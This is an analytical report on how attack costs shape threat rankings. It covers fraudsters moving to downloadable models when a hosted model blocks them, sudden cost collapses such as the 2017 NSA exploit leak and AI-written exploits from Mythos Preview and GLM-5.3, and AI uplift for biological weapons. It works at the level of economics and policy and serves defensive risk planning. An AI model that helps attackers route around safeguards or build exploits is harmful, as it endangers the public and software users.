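The best-known evidence of substitution comes from airports. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that hijackings fell after airports introduced metal detectors in 1973, but that other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Counting only hijackings would therefore overstate the detectors' benefit, which was the harm from the hijackings they prevented minus the harm from the extra hostage-taking.

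The National Research Council expected attackers to change targets as well as methods. If companies leave large cities to avoid attacks and the cities then improve their security, terrorists may follow the companies to less protected places.

Attackers don't always switch to another method when one is blocked. When booter customers could no longer pay through PayPal, few switched to Bitcoin, probably because it was more trouble than the attack was worth to them. How many attackers switch depends on how much more money or effort the next option takes.

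### Three routes to the same crime

Suppose 1,000 fraudsters want to break into the same kind of account, and each can use any of three routes. The most each would pay is spread evenly from $0 to $1,000. All the figures are invented.

| Route | Cost per attack | Fraudsters who attack if this is the cheapest route left |
|---|---|---|
| AI model on a company's website | $100 | 900 |
| Downloaded AI model on rented computers | $160 | 840 |
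| Hired human specialist | $900 | 100 |

At first, 900 fraudsters use the company's model. If the company blocks them completely, 840 move to the downloaded model and only 60 give up. A planner who assigned each route a fixed likelihood would have expected 900 fewer attacks. The block only raises the cost of the crime from $100 to $160, the cost of using the downloaded model. A partial safeguard that raised the cost of using the company's model to $160 would have had the same effect.

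Blocking the downloaded model alone would prevent no attacks, because nobody is using it. Blocking both AI routes would leave only the specialist and prevent 800 attacks. A planner who valued each defence separately would add 60 and 0 prevented attacks and miss most of the benefit of blocking both.

These figures assume that everyone can use the downloaded model. If 300 of the 1,000 fraudsters lack the skill to run it, their next option is the specialist at $900. Blocking the company's model would then stop 282 attacks, 240 of them by these novices, who have no good alternative, and 42 by the others.

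Blocking a route can also make matters worse. If each attack with the downloaded model did 10% more harm, for instance because no company was watching for suspicious requests, 840 attacks would do as much harm as 924 of the old ones, and total harm would rise.

### Safeguards on one AI model

When an AI developer blocks an attacker from using its model, the attacker can switch to the best alternative available. The cost of an attack with the developer's model is therefore a poor measure of what its safeguards achieve. The developer needs to know how much more the same attack would cost with other models or without AI.

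Blocking attackers from a model may not raise their costs at all. In the *DoGNAVY-Exploit* tests, the downloadable GLM-5.3 cost less per successful exploit than GPT-5.5. Attackers who wanted the cheapest exploits of that kind had no reason to use GPT-5.5, so blocking their access would have prevented nothing. The cost increase would be large for any task that only GPT-5.5 could do. Developers should therefore measure it separately for each misuse scenario, and again whenever a comparable model appears.

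Safeguards on one model are most useful when that model is well ahead of the others, or when the likely attackers are novices who can't set up an alternative. They do less against skilled groups, who can easily switch to another model. If safeguards push those groups to run models on their own computers, the developer also can no longer see what they are doing.

When several companies offer similar models, the value of one company's safeguards depends on what the others do. If two companies each offered the $100 route in the invented case and the only other option were the specialist, either company acting alone would prevent no attacks, while both together would prevent 800. The National Research Council describes the same problem in other industries. Each firm has less reason to invest in security if its neighbours don't, so all of them can end up unprotected even though they would all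 be better off if everyone invested. Its example is the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. By its account, the bomb entered the system in Malta, where checks were minimal, and nobody inspected the bag in Frankfurt or London because each airport assumed someone already had.

The committee suggested that trade associations could set common rules, and pointed to an association of US chemical distributors that required outside audits and expelled members who broke its code. AI companies could adopt similar rules for the models they host. But they can't recall a model that attackers have already downloaded, so however many companies join, their safeguards can't raise the cost of an attack above what it would be with the best downloadable model.

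## Sudden falls in attack cost

A *cost collapse* is a sudden, large fall in attacker cost, usually because a tool or method becomes widely available. The release of a single AI model or stolen hacking tool can cause one within a day, making a ranking out of date even if the planner measured every cost correctly the week before.

### The 2017 leak

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published online a set of Microsoft Windows exploits that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and kept secret. Two worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, used these exploits to spread. WannaCry struck in May, encrypting files and demanding a ransom, and NotPetya struck in late June, destroying data. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about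 $10 billion.

A planner ranking threats by cost in March 2017 would reasonably have put such a worm near the bottom, because it needs what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, which spreads without any action by the victim, gives the attacker extensive control and works on widely used software. They judge that developing one is much harder than the rest of the job, often by a factor of ten or more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the exploit costs $2 million and everything else costs $200,000. Once the exploit is free, the cost of the attack falls 11-fold, from $2.2 million to $200,000, even though the attackers and their targets haven't changed.

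WannaCry came 59 days after Microsoft published a fix, according to *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), so the worm worked only on computers whose owners hadn't installed the update.

WannaCry and NotPetya could have done much more damage in 2017. An accidental "kill switch" halted WannaCry after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion in damage. A planner who uses the 2017 losses to estimate the severity of the next such worm may therefore underestimate it by a factor of 10 or more.

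Free exploits did not lead to hundreds of worms on the scale of WannaCry and NotPetya, which Western governments blamed on North Korea and Russia respectively. The patch may have limited further attacks, since each new one gave owners another reason to install it. A shortage of willing attackers probably doesn't explain the low number, because individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, when computers were easier to attack.

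### Car thefts and hijacked cameras

Around 2021, social media videos began to show how to start certain Hyundai and Kia cars without the key. Many of the cars the two companies had sold in the United States since 2011 lacked an immobiliser, an electronic lock that stops the engine from starting without the right key. Insurance claims for stolen Hyundais and Kias rose from one or two per 1,000 insured cars in the first half of 2020 to about eleven in the first half of 2023.

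The thieves had never needed much money, but they had lacked a piece of knowledge. The videos supplied it to teenagers who wanted a joyride as well as to people who wanted a car to sell. A planner who estimated the theft's cost in dollars would have seen almost no change, and ten years of data on past thefts would have been reassuring.

Mirai was malicious software that took over internet-connected cameras and home routers and used them to flood websites with traffic. Its author published the source code at the end of September 2016. The network operator Level 3 counted about 213,000 infected devices before the release and about 493,000 within three weeks after it. In October, attackers used Mirai to disrupt Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, making many popular sites unreachable for hours.

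The software became free, but the number of infected devices only a little more than doubled, because the copycats were competing for the same poorly protected cameras and routers. As with Herley and Florêncio's phishers, a cheaper method attracts more attackers but doesn't increase the number of potential victims.

### Which attacks can collapse

Rodriguez and colleagues argue that AI could let many more people carry out advanced attacks by automating the expensive stages. This "cost collapse" argument applies only where expense has kept people out, rather than fear of prison or the difficulty of collecting the money. It also depends on how much of the total cost AI removes.

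If a stage that makes up a share *s* of an attack's total cost becomes free, the total falls by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). For the worm with the invented figures above, *s* is 91% and the cost falls 11-fold. For the average attack in the survey of Google's experts, making both weaponisation and exploitation free would reduce the cost less than twofold.

The cost of attacking physical equipment is hard to cut in this way. Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel used to damage centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site, cost millions to tens of millions of dollars to write. Halstead and Righetti report that the head of the CIA at the time put the whole operation, including human spies and mock centrifuges for testing, at $1–2 billion. If the software cost $20 million of a $1.5 billion total, getting it for free would have saved a little over 1%. A leak like the one in 2017 is therefore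 weak evidence that a blackout has become more likely.

### Exploit development in 2026

There was little evidence that AI had caused a sudden fall in attack cost until Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model could write working exploits for flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs on web pages. It did so 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had done so twice in several hundred attempts. A month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

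The model gained this skill through general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this, so a planner who watches only for specialised hacking tools can miss the next jump in capability.

A thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and turned up a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but an attacker would have to pay for the failed runs too. Engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

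Xiao and colleagues then tested flaws that software makers had already fixed but where many users hadn't yet installed the fix. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In 2020 the security company Mandiant found that 16 of 25 such flaws had taken a month or more to exploit. On 21 Windows flaws, Mythos Preview produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. At the $500,000 a year that Rodriguez and colleagues used for an expert, four weeks of work costs about $38,000, which suggests that the cost of this stage fell roughly 19-fold.

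Microsoft publishes a forecast of whether attackers will exploit each flaw, and had rated 14 of the 21 "less likely" or "unlikely". Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and 5 of the other 7. It also built a full exploit for one of the flaws rated "unlikely". The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the flaws Microsoft considered safer were harder for the model. Microsoft had calibrated its ratings to human researchers, and they no longer measured difficulty for an attacker with this model. They may still help predict which flaws attackers want to use.

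These tests cover one stage of an attack. The Firefox tests used the browser's JavaScript engine on its own, and the Windows exploits only help someone who already has access to the computer.

Forecasters had not expected such fast progress. Halstead and Righetti's survey, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026, asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. The median answer was 2031 among cybersecurity experts and 2029 among forecasters with strong track records. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, but they did not count the condition as met, because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards.

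### How fast AI gets cheaper

Costs also fall between these jumps, because the same AI performance becomes cheaper every month. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In one case, the cost of answering a question on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

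When a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score falls 66% a quarter, equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. An attack that AI has only just made possible is therefore likely to get cheaper much faster than one it has been able to do for years.

None of the five tests measures hacking, and other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall in price at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Because the estimates differ so widely, a planner should try more than one rate.

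The price of an attack falls more slowly than the price of AI, because people still do some of the work. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 of model use and $2,000 of human work (both figures are invented). The table assumes that model prices fall 13-fold a year and the cost of the human work stays the same.

| Time | Model use | Human work | Total | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $10,000 | $2,000 | $12,000 | – |
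| After 3 months | $5,270 | $2,000 | $7,270 | 1.7-fold |
| After 1 year | $770 | $2,000 | $2,770 | 4.3-fold |
| After 2 years | $60 | $2,000 | $2,060 | 5.8-fold |

After a year the attack is 4.3 times cheaper, not 13 times, and it can never become more than 6 times cheaper while the human work costs $2,000. With a cost elasticity of 2, a 13-fold fall would multiply the number of attacks by 169, but a 4.3-fold fall multiplies it by about 19. With an elasticity of 0.2, the figures are 1.7 and 1.3, so using the 13-fold figure by mistake makes little difference.

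The human work an attack requires can also fall suddenly. If a new model needs so little supervision that the $2,000 for human work shrinks to $200, the total cost after a year is $970, about a 12-fold drop. Planners should record how much human help each test needed, because it can change more than the price.

The same arithmetic shows when an attack will come within a particular attacker's reach:

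years until affordable = ln(model cost ÷ (budget − human cost)) ÷ ln(yearly fall in price)

An attacker with $5,000 has $3,000 left for the model after paying for the human work, and the model's cost falls to that level in about 5.6 months. If the cost falls fivefold a year instead, this takes nine months. An attacker with $1,500 can't afford the attack at any model price, because the human work alone costs $2,000.

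### From restricted model to free download

Anthropic first released Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could fix flaws before similar models became common. Such a head start lasts until someone publishes a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking skill, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and a little below Mythos Preview (165). Some of these scores come from only a few tests. The UK AI Security Institute similarly estimated that the gap was four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to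 Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The gap in general ability can be shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days on 3 December.

In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, described a practical consequence of that lag. Epoch AI's researchers ran GLM-5.3 offline against six recent versions of Firefox. For about $1,000 each, and without human help, the model used fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers could not repeat the result on Chrome.

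The $1,000 and Anthropic's $2,000 don't show that the price halved, because Anthropic's figure is for a different task on Windows. But the test shows that an attack on a browser with over 200 million users no longer requires access to a restricted model. An elite exploit is still harder to build, because it has to spread without anyone visiting a web page.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of the harm

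A sharp fall in attack cost does not always bring the expected harm, sometimes because the attack was already cheap. Before the 2024 elections, many officials and journalists warned that cheap AI fakes of politicians would flood campaigns. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes from that year and found no intent to deceive in half of them. For the deceptive ones, they judged that people could have made similar content cheaply without AI. A selectively edited real video, for example, can mislead as well as a fabricated one.

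The fakes have improved since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, US adults recognised images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to chance. This weakens any argument that voters will spot the fakes, but it doesn't affect Kapoor and Narayanan's point, because the price of making a fake never limited political deception.

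The forecasts about Mythos are harder to judge. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. By early autumn anyone could download GLM-5.3, which *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) treats as having crossed the same threshold. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, Lambert had seen little public evidence of a change and concluded that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been more or less fine.

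An unusual number of serious flaws and incidents followed, which some security experts called "Black October". *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes them to AI finding flaws and helping hackers use them. Lambert mostly stood by the earlier view, but with less confidence, and decided that "fine" understated the cost and disruption of the repairs.

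Four sets of numbers bear on the dispute, and each measures something different.

- Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, as Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, found. Many of these come from defenders who are looking harder, so the count measures discovery and not attacks.
- Polls in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*. The polls predate October and would miss most attacks on companies.
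- A Reuters survey of security firms found sharp rises in incidents and some unprecedented demand for help, as International Business Times' *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Are Overwhelming Security Firms, Leaving Hacking Victims Without Help* (2026) reported on 1 December. The survey does not separate AI's effect from everything else.
- *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists 27 attacks with stated or suspected AI use in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out some of the attack itself in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. Growing press interest accounts for part of the rise, but it can't easily explain why AI's role in the attacks changed so much.

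Together they suggest that harm to organisations is rising while households have noticed little. Forecasts of immediate disaster were wrong for at least five months. WannaCry came four weeks after the Shadow Brokers' leak, but that leak contained finished exploits, whereas a downloaded model still needs someone to run it, choose targets and use the access. Planners should expect a longer delay when a general ability becomes available, and not treat a quiet first few months as proof that the forecast failed.

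### How defenders can undo a collapse

Defenders can raise the cost of an attack again, or reduce what the attacker gains from it. Computer worms are the clearest example of the cost going back up. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers used them to infect thousands to tens of millions of computers, until better security put such attacks beyond individuals and only states could carry out major ones. After the thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars, the companies offered a free software update in 2023, and theft claims were roughly half as common for cars with the update as for similar cars without it.

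The speed of exploit development matters most for flaws that already have a fix. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes changes to its code before users receive them, with a median wait of 19 days for the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied. When an exploit took an expert a month, users had the update first. Mythos Preview built its first exploit in just under an hour. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

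Suppose, with invented figures, that an exploit costs $2,000 and earns the attacker $150 for each day that users remain unprotected. Over 19 days it earns $2,850 and is worth building. Over 7 days it earns only $1,050, so a profit-seeking thief would not build it, even at the same cost. If the target is a medical device that gets updates once a year, the exploit earns almost $55,000. Planners should therefore split a threat by how fast the targets update, since the same fall in attack cost can expose slow-updating targets for years without affecting others.

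Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical software to programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and adding protections that make entire families of exploits useless. These changes take years, but faster exploit writing can't undo them as it can a fix for a single flaw.

Giving defenders early access to a powerful model has been less clearly successful. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about giving vetted defenders a four-month head start before an open-weight release. The median answer was that this would reduce the risk from worms, but several people doubted that four months was enough, and the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents per round. When Anthropic began its own early-access programme in April 2026, makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. The lag of six to seven months gives defenders a little longer,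 but it helps only if someone writes, tests and installs the fixes in that time.

### When to estimate again

A planner can prepare for a sudden fall in attack cost by recording why each low-ranked threat ranks low. "Unlikely because the exploit takes an expert several months" is more useful than "unlikely because it costs $300,000" because it identifies what to watch for, and a single news story can show that it no longer holds. With the reasons on file, someone can find within an hour every ranking that a new tool affects.

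The most useful warning signs come from events that have preceded a fall in cost, or shown one under way.

| Warning sign | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes a tool or method that does the hardest stage | NSA exploits, April 2017; Mirai's code, September 2016 | Re-rank the affected attacks within days, and check whether a fix exists |
| A leading model makes a jump on that stage | 2 exploits to 181 on the same Firefox flaws, April 2026 | Re-test at once, and assume a downloadable equivalent in four to seven months |
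| An open-weight model matches the jump | GLM-5.3 against Firefox, autumn 2026 | Remove the assumption that safeguards or account bans raise the cost |
| A rating that used to separate hard from easy stops doing so | Microsoft's forecasts for Windows flaws | Stop using the rating until someone recalibrates it |
| AI takes over more of the work in recorded attacks | 13 of 80 cases in 2025, 79 of 177 in 2026 | Re-estimate the human part of the cost |

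Regular reviews catch gradual falls in cost that go unreported. Updating the model cost in every estimate each quarter keeps it within about a factor of two of the current price, while a yearly update can leave it 13 times too high. For an attack that AI has only recently made possible, the price drops about 30% a month, so monthly updates are worthwhile for the first six months. The general lag that Raschka calculated is also about a quarter, so each review should include the newest open-weight models.

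Measuring the human part of the cost requires new tests with people or with unaided models. These take longer, so running them twice a year is reasonable. Once a year, planners should also use the latest records of what attackers are doing to replace outdated entries in their basket of typical attacks, just as statisticians who measure inflation replace goods that people no longer buy.

Planners should review attacks close to a threshold more often than the regular calendar requires. If the formula above shows that a large group of attackers will be able to afford an attack in six months, the planner should hold the next review in three months and start on the defence immediately, because fixes such as changing an update schedule can take as long as the price takes to fall.

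## Biological weapons and other rare, determined attackers

Forecasting when an attack will become affordable is useful if many people would carry it out once the price fell. But only a handful of people may want to carry out the most destructive attacks, and they aren't after a profit. These attacks are so rare that planners can't measure how their frequency changes with price. Biological weapons are the clearest example, and one well-known ranking of weapons by cost was badly wrong about them.

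### The cheapest weapon on paper

In 1969 a group of experts gave a UN panel estimates of the cost per square kilometre of a large-scale attack on civilians. Jewish Virtual Library's *Biological Terrorism* quotes their figures from a 1987 book by Douglass and Livingstone.

| Weapon | Estimated cost per square kilometre |
|---|---|
| Conventional | $2,000 |
| Nuclear | $800 |
| Nerve gas | $600 |
| Biological | $1 |

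By these figures, a biological attack costs 1/2,000 as much as a conventional one. Biological attacks would then be about 4.6 times as common as conventional ones at a cost elasticity of 0.2, the low value from Google's bug bounties, and 2,000 times as common at an elasticity of 1. In reality, armies and terrorists rely almost entirely on guns and explosives.

The figures leave out most of the cost. The United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969), by fourteen consultant experts, gives no price per square kilometre in its chapter on economics. The experts concluded that these weapons were "not a cheap substitute for other kinds of weapon". A country would still need a conventional army, so the new weapons would be an extra expense. It would also have to pay for safe storage, testing and a means of delivery, which would cost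 more than the biological material itself. The $1 figure is therefore, at most, the running cost for a state that has already paid for everything else.

U Thant, the UN Secretary-General, wrote in the foreword that countries could make such weapons "quite cheaply, quickly and secretly". He was comparing them with nuclear weapons, so his remark and the experts' conclusion can both be right. A planner who reads that a weapon is cheap needs to know what the writer is comparing it with.

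The experts also doubted that the weapons were worth having. Nobody could predict how far or for how long a disease would spread, and it could reach the country that released it. Using them could provoke escalation. A government that takes these risks seriously has reason to hold back even if the attack costs little, but a group that wants mass death and doesn't fear punishment may not.

Later writers disagreed more about skill than about money. *Biological Terrorism* cites start-up cost estimates of at most $100,000 and of less than $1 million, both of which many groups could afford. Some of the writers it quotes thought almost anyone could do the work, but in 1976 Mengel considered it highly unlikely that one person could.

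### A short record

*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons by Violent Non-State Actors* counts 565 events from 1990 to 2020. Of these, 434 involved chemical agents, 123 biological, 57 radiological and 18 nuclear, and some involved more than one type. That is about 14 chemical and four biological events a year. Chemical events were 3.5 times as common as biological ones, although the 1969 comparison put the cost of nerve gas at 600 times that of biological weapons.

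The most common agent in the 123 biological events was ricin, a plant poison that doesn't spread from person to person, so the total isn't a count of attempts to start an epidemic. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Philipp Bleek of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies knew of only two cases in which people outside government tried to make biological weapons and spread them through the air. One was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's effort in the 1990s, and the other was the anthrax letters of 2001.

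No attack by a non-state group caused an epidemic in those 31 years. When something hasn't happened in *n* years, the highest yearly rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is about 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3 ÷ 31, or roughly 10% a year. The record is consistent with one such attack every ten years, but also with one every ten thousand years.

#### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme that investigators have uncovered. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) describes how the group failed to make a weapon capable of mass casualties despite its impressive resources, dedicated staff and high motivation. Rosenau concluded that such weapons may be far harder to make than many people had claimed.

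Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a study of why the cult failed, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which drew on the accounts of key insiders, some of them in prison in Japan. At the launch of the first edition, Danzig said that a suitably trained person can follow a recipe to make chemical weapons, while biological work requires a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Aum did produce the nerve agent sarin, which it released on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing more than a dozen people.

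Bleek found that repeated failures didn't discourage Aum. A fraudster who keeps losing money will eventually do something else, but Aum kept trying and also pursued another weapon. Making biological weapons harder to produce might therefore have prevented an epidemic without preventing an attack.

#### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to US media organisations and members of Congress. The letters infected 22 people, five of whom died. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone, but no court tested the evidence at trial. Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, died in an apparent suicide in July 2008 as investigators were closing in, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. closes case on anthrax letters*.

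If the investigators were right about Ivins, the attacker already had the training and the laboratory, so an estimate of what an outsider would have to spend would have been irrelevant. Cost estimates also leave out an attacker's state of mind. A federal judge later authorised a panel of experts to examine Ivins's mental health, and the panel reported its findings in *The Amerithrax Case*.

Aum had the money and wanted to carry out a biological attack, but couldn't acquire the skill. On the official account, Ivins had the skill for years before he became willing to use it. Serious attacks may have been rare because few people had both the skill and the willingness to use it.

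### Motive and hands-on skill

One reading of these cases is that cost is useless for ranking biological threats, because motive and hands-on skill decide whether an attack happens. This reading explains why attackers have hardly ever chosen the weapon that was cheapest in 1969, and why a rich cult failed where a government scientist probably succeeded.

The argument is strong against estimates in dollars but weaker against estimates of attacker cost that include skill and access, which were harder for Aum to obtain than money. The cult's failure shows that a high attacker cost can stop a willing group. If somebody had given it the missing skill, the same motive might have led to a much worse attack.

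There are also too few cases to prove much. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* treats the cult as a key data point because there are so few others. A single failure can't show that most groups with similar resources would fail. By the usual statistical method, one failure in one attempt is consistent with a success rate as high as 95%, at 95% confidence.

### One more willing attacker

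Cost can still matter as a threshold. A determined attacker will spend everything available, but a fall in price from $10 million to $1 million doesn't help one who can't do the laboratory work. That attacker can act once the last obstacle is removed.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on preventing pandemics, makes the best-known argument of this kind. In written testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) said that, as far as anyone knew, no actors had access to a credible pandemic-class weapon, but that he expected thousands to acquire one in the near future. His main concern was research that predicts which viruses could cause a pandemic, because publishing the results would tell potential attackers which virus to look for. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), he warned that tens of thousands of skilled people would have the necessary information within a decade.

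Suppose, with invented figures, that two people a year are willing to start an epidemic and that 0.1% of such people are able to. The expected number of attacks is 2 × 0.001 = 0.002, so the formula for the chance of at least one attack gives 0.2% a year. If 5% are able to, the expected number rises to 0.1 and the yearly chance to 9.5%. The risk is then almost 50 times as high, even though the number of willing people is the same.

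Unlike a phishing boom, this increase doesn't limit itself, because one successful release could cause a pandemic without any others.

Esvelt estimates how many people could start a pandemic, so planners still need to estimate how many would. Suppose 30,000 people could. If one in a million of them chose to in a given year, the yearly chance would be about 3%. If one in 100 million did, it would be 0.03%.

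Ability and willingness to attack may also be connected. People usually acquire laboratory skill over years of study, among colleagues who might notice something wrong. If AI let people gain that skill alone, dangerous people might make up a larger share of the newly skilled than of today's biologists. Nobody has measured this, but the possibility is a reason to be careful about assuming that novices would match the good record of trained scientists.

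### The skill that AI may not supply

Sceptics doubt that AI removes the main obstacle, which is the practical work, because a chatbot can explain a procedure but the user still has to carry it out, notice when something goes wrong and try again. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* notes that laboratory robots are not widespread and that even advanced laboratories usually need human help. It also describes a trend in the other direction, since AI can now write the code that runs some of this equipment.

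The best test so far is a randomised trial at Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no hands-on laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus. The researchers used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

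Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Too few people succeeded to show a difference between the groups. Hong and colleagues also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

AI did seem to help people get further. At 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, more of the AI group got that far, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. But models often gave wrong answers on the task that required choosing genetic material, and novices couldn't always tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits Danzig's point about hands-on skill.

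The trial is weaker evidence of no effect than the headline suggests, because so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models it tested are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate.

The study was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But participants had only eight weeks and four hours of training in using AI, and they could not ask anyone for help. A committed group like Aum would have years, several staff members and a much stronger reason to persist.

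About one in fifteen beginners without AI completed the core tasks using only the web, which is evidence against the view that hands-on skill can only pass from teacher to student. This figure doesn't measure how many could carry out an attack, because the tasks were simplified and the study left out the difficult work of combining them. But people learned to keep cells alive far more often than the researchers had expected.

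### Expert forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The participants then repeated the estimate under various assumptions about AI. The study is titled *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

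A second group of 77 forecasters predicted the results of the Active Site trial and estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak, including one from a laboratory accident, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes their predictions and how they reacted. The table gives the median answers, which for the first survey are the experts' medians.

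| Survey | Assumption | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 0.3% |
| First | AI matches the best team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| First | AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| First | The same, with safeguards on AI and checks on orders of genetic material | 0.4% |
| Second | 5% of novices with AI complete the core laboratory tasks | 0.3% |
| Second | 25% complete them | 0.7% |
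| Second | 50% complete them | 1.3% |

Most experts in the first survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply a yearly risk of about 1.5% now. But Active Site participants who could use o3 and other models were no better at finishing the core tasks than those who could not. The virology test measured what a model knows, and the experts seem to have assumed that novices could put that knowledge to use.

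The second group also overestimated how many novices would finish. Its median prediction was 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while people with strong forecasting records predicted 8% and 16%. Specialists may find it hard to imagine how a beginner fails. This is a reason to be wary of effort scores for novices when the experts assigning them have never watched novices work.

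After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters had disagreed widely before the results, with the middle half of their estimates running from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives an estimate of similar size using a different method. It estimates risk from AI test results using historical cases, expert judgement and the rates of comparable events. If AI let an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI equates this increase to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per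 epidemic.

### What developers concluded in 2026

The leading developers now test their models against biological thresholds before release. These thresholds describe whom a model could help and how much, so they concern the share of would-be attackers who are able to attack, rather than how many people want to.

Anthropic uses two levels, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2, the higher level, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 but called the decision about CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic reached the same result for Mythos 5.1, again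 with some uncertainty.

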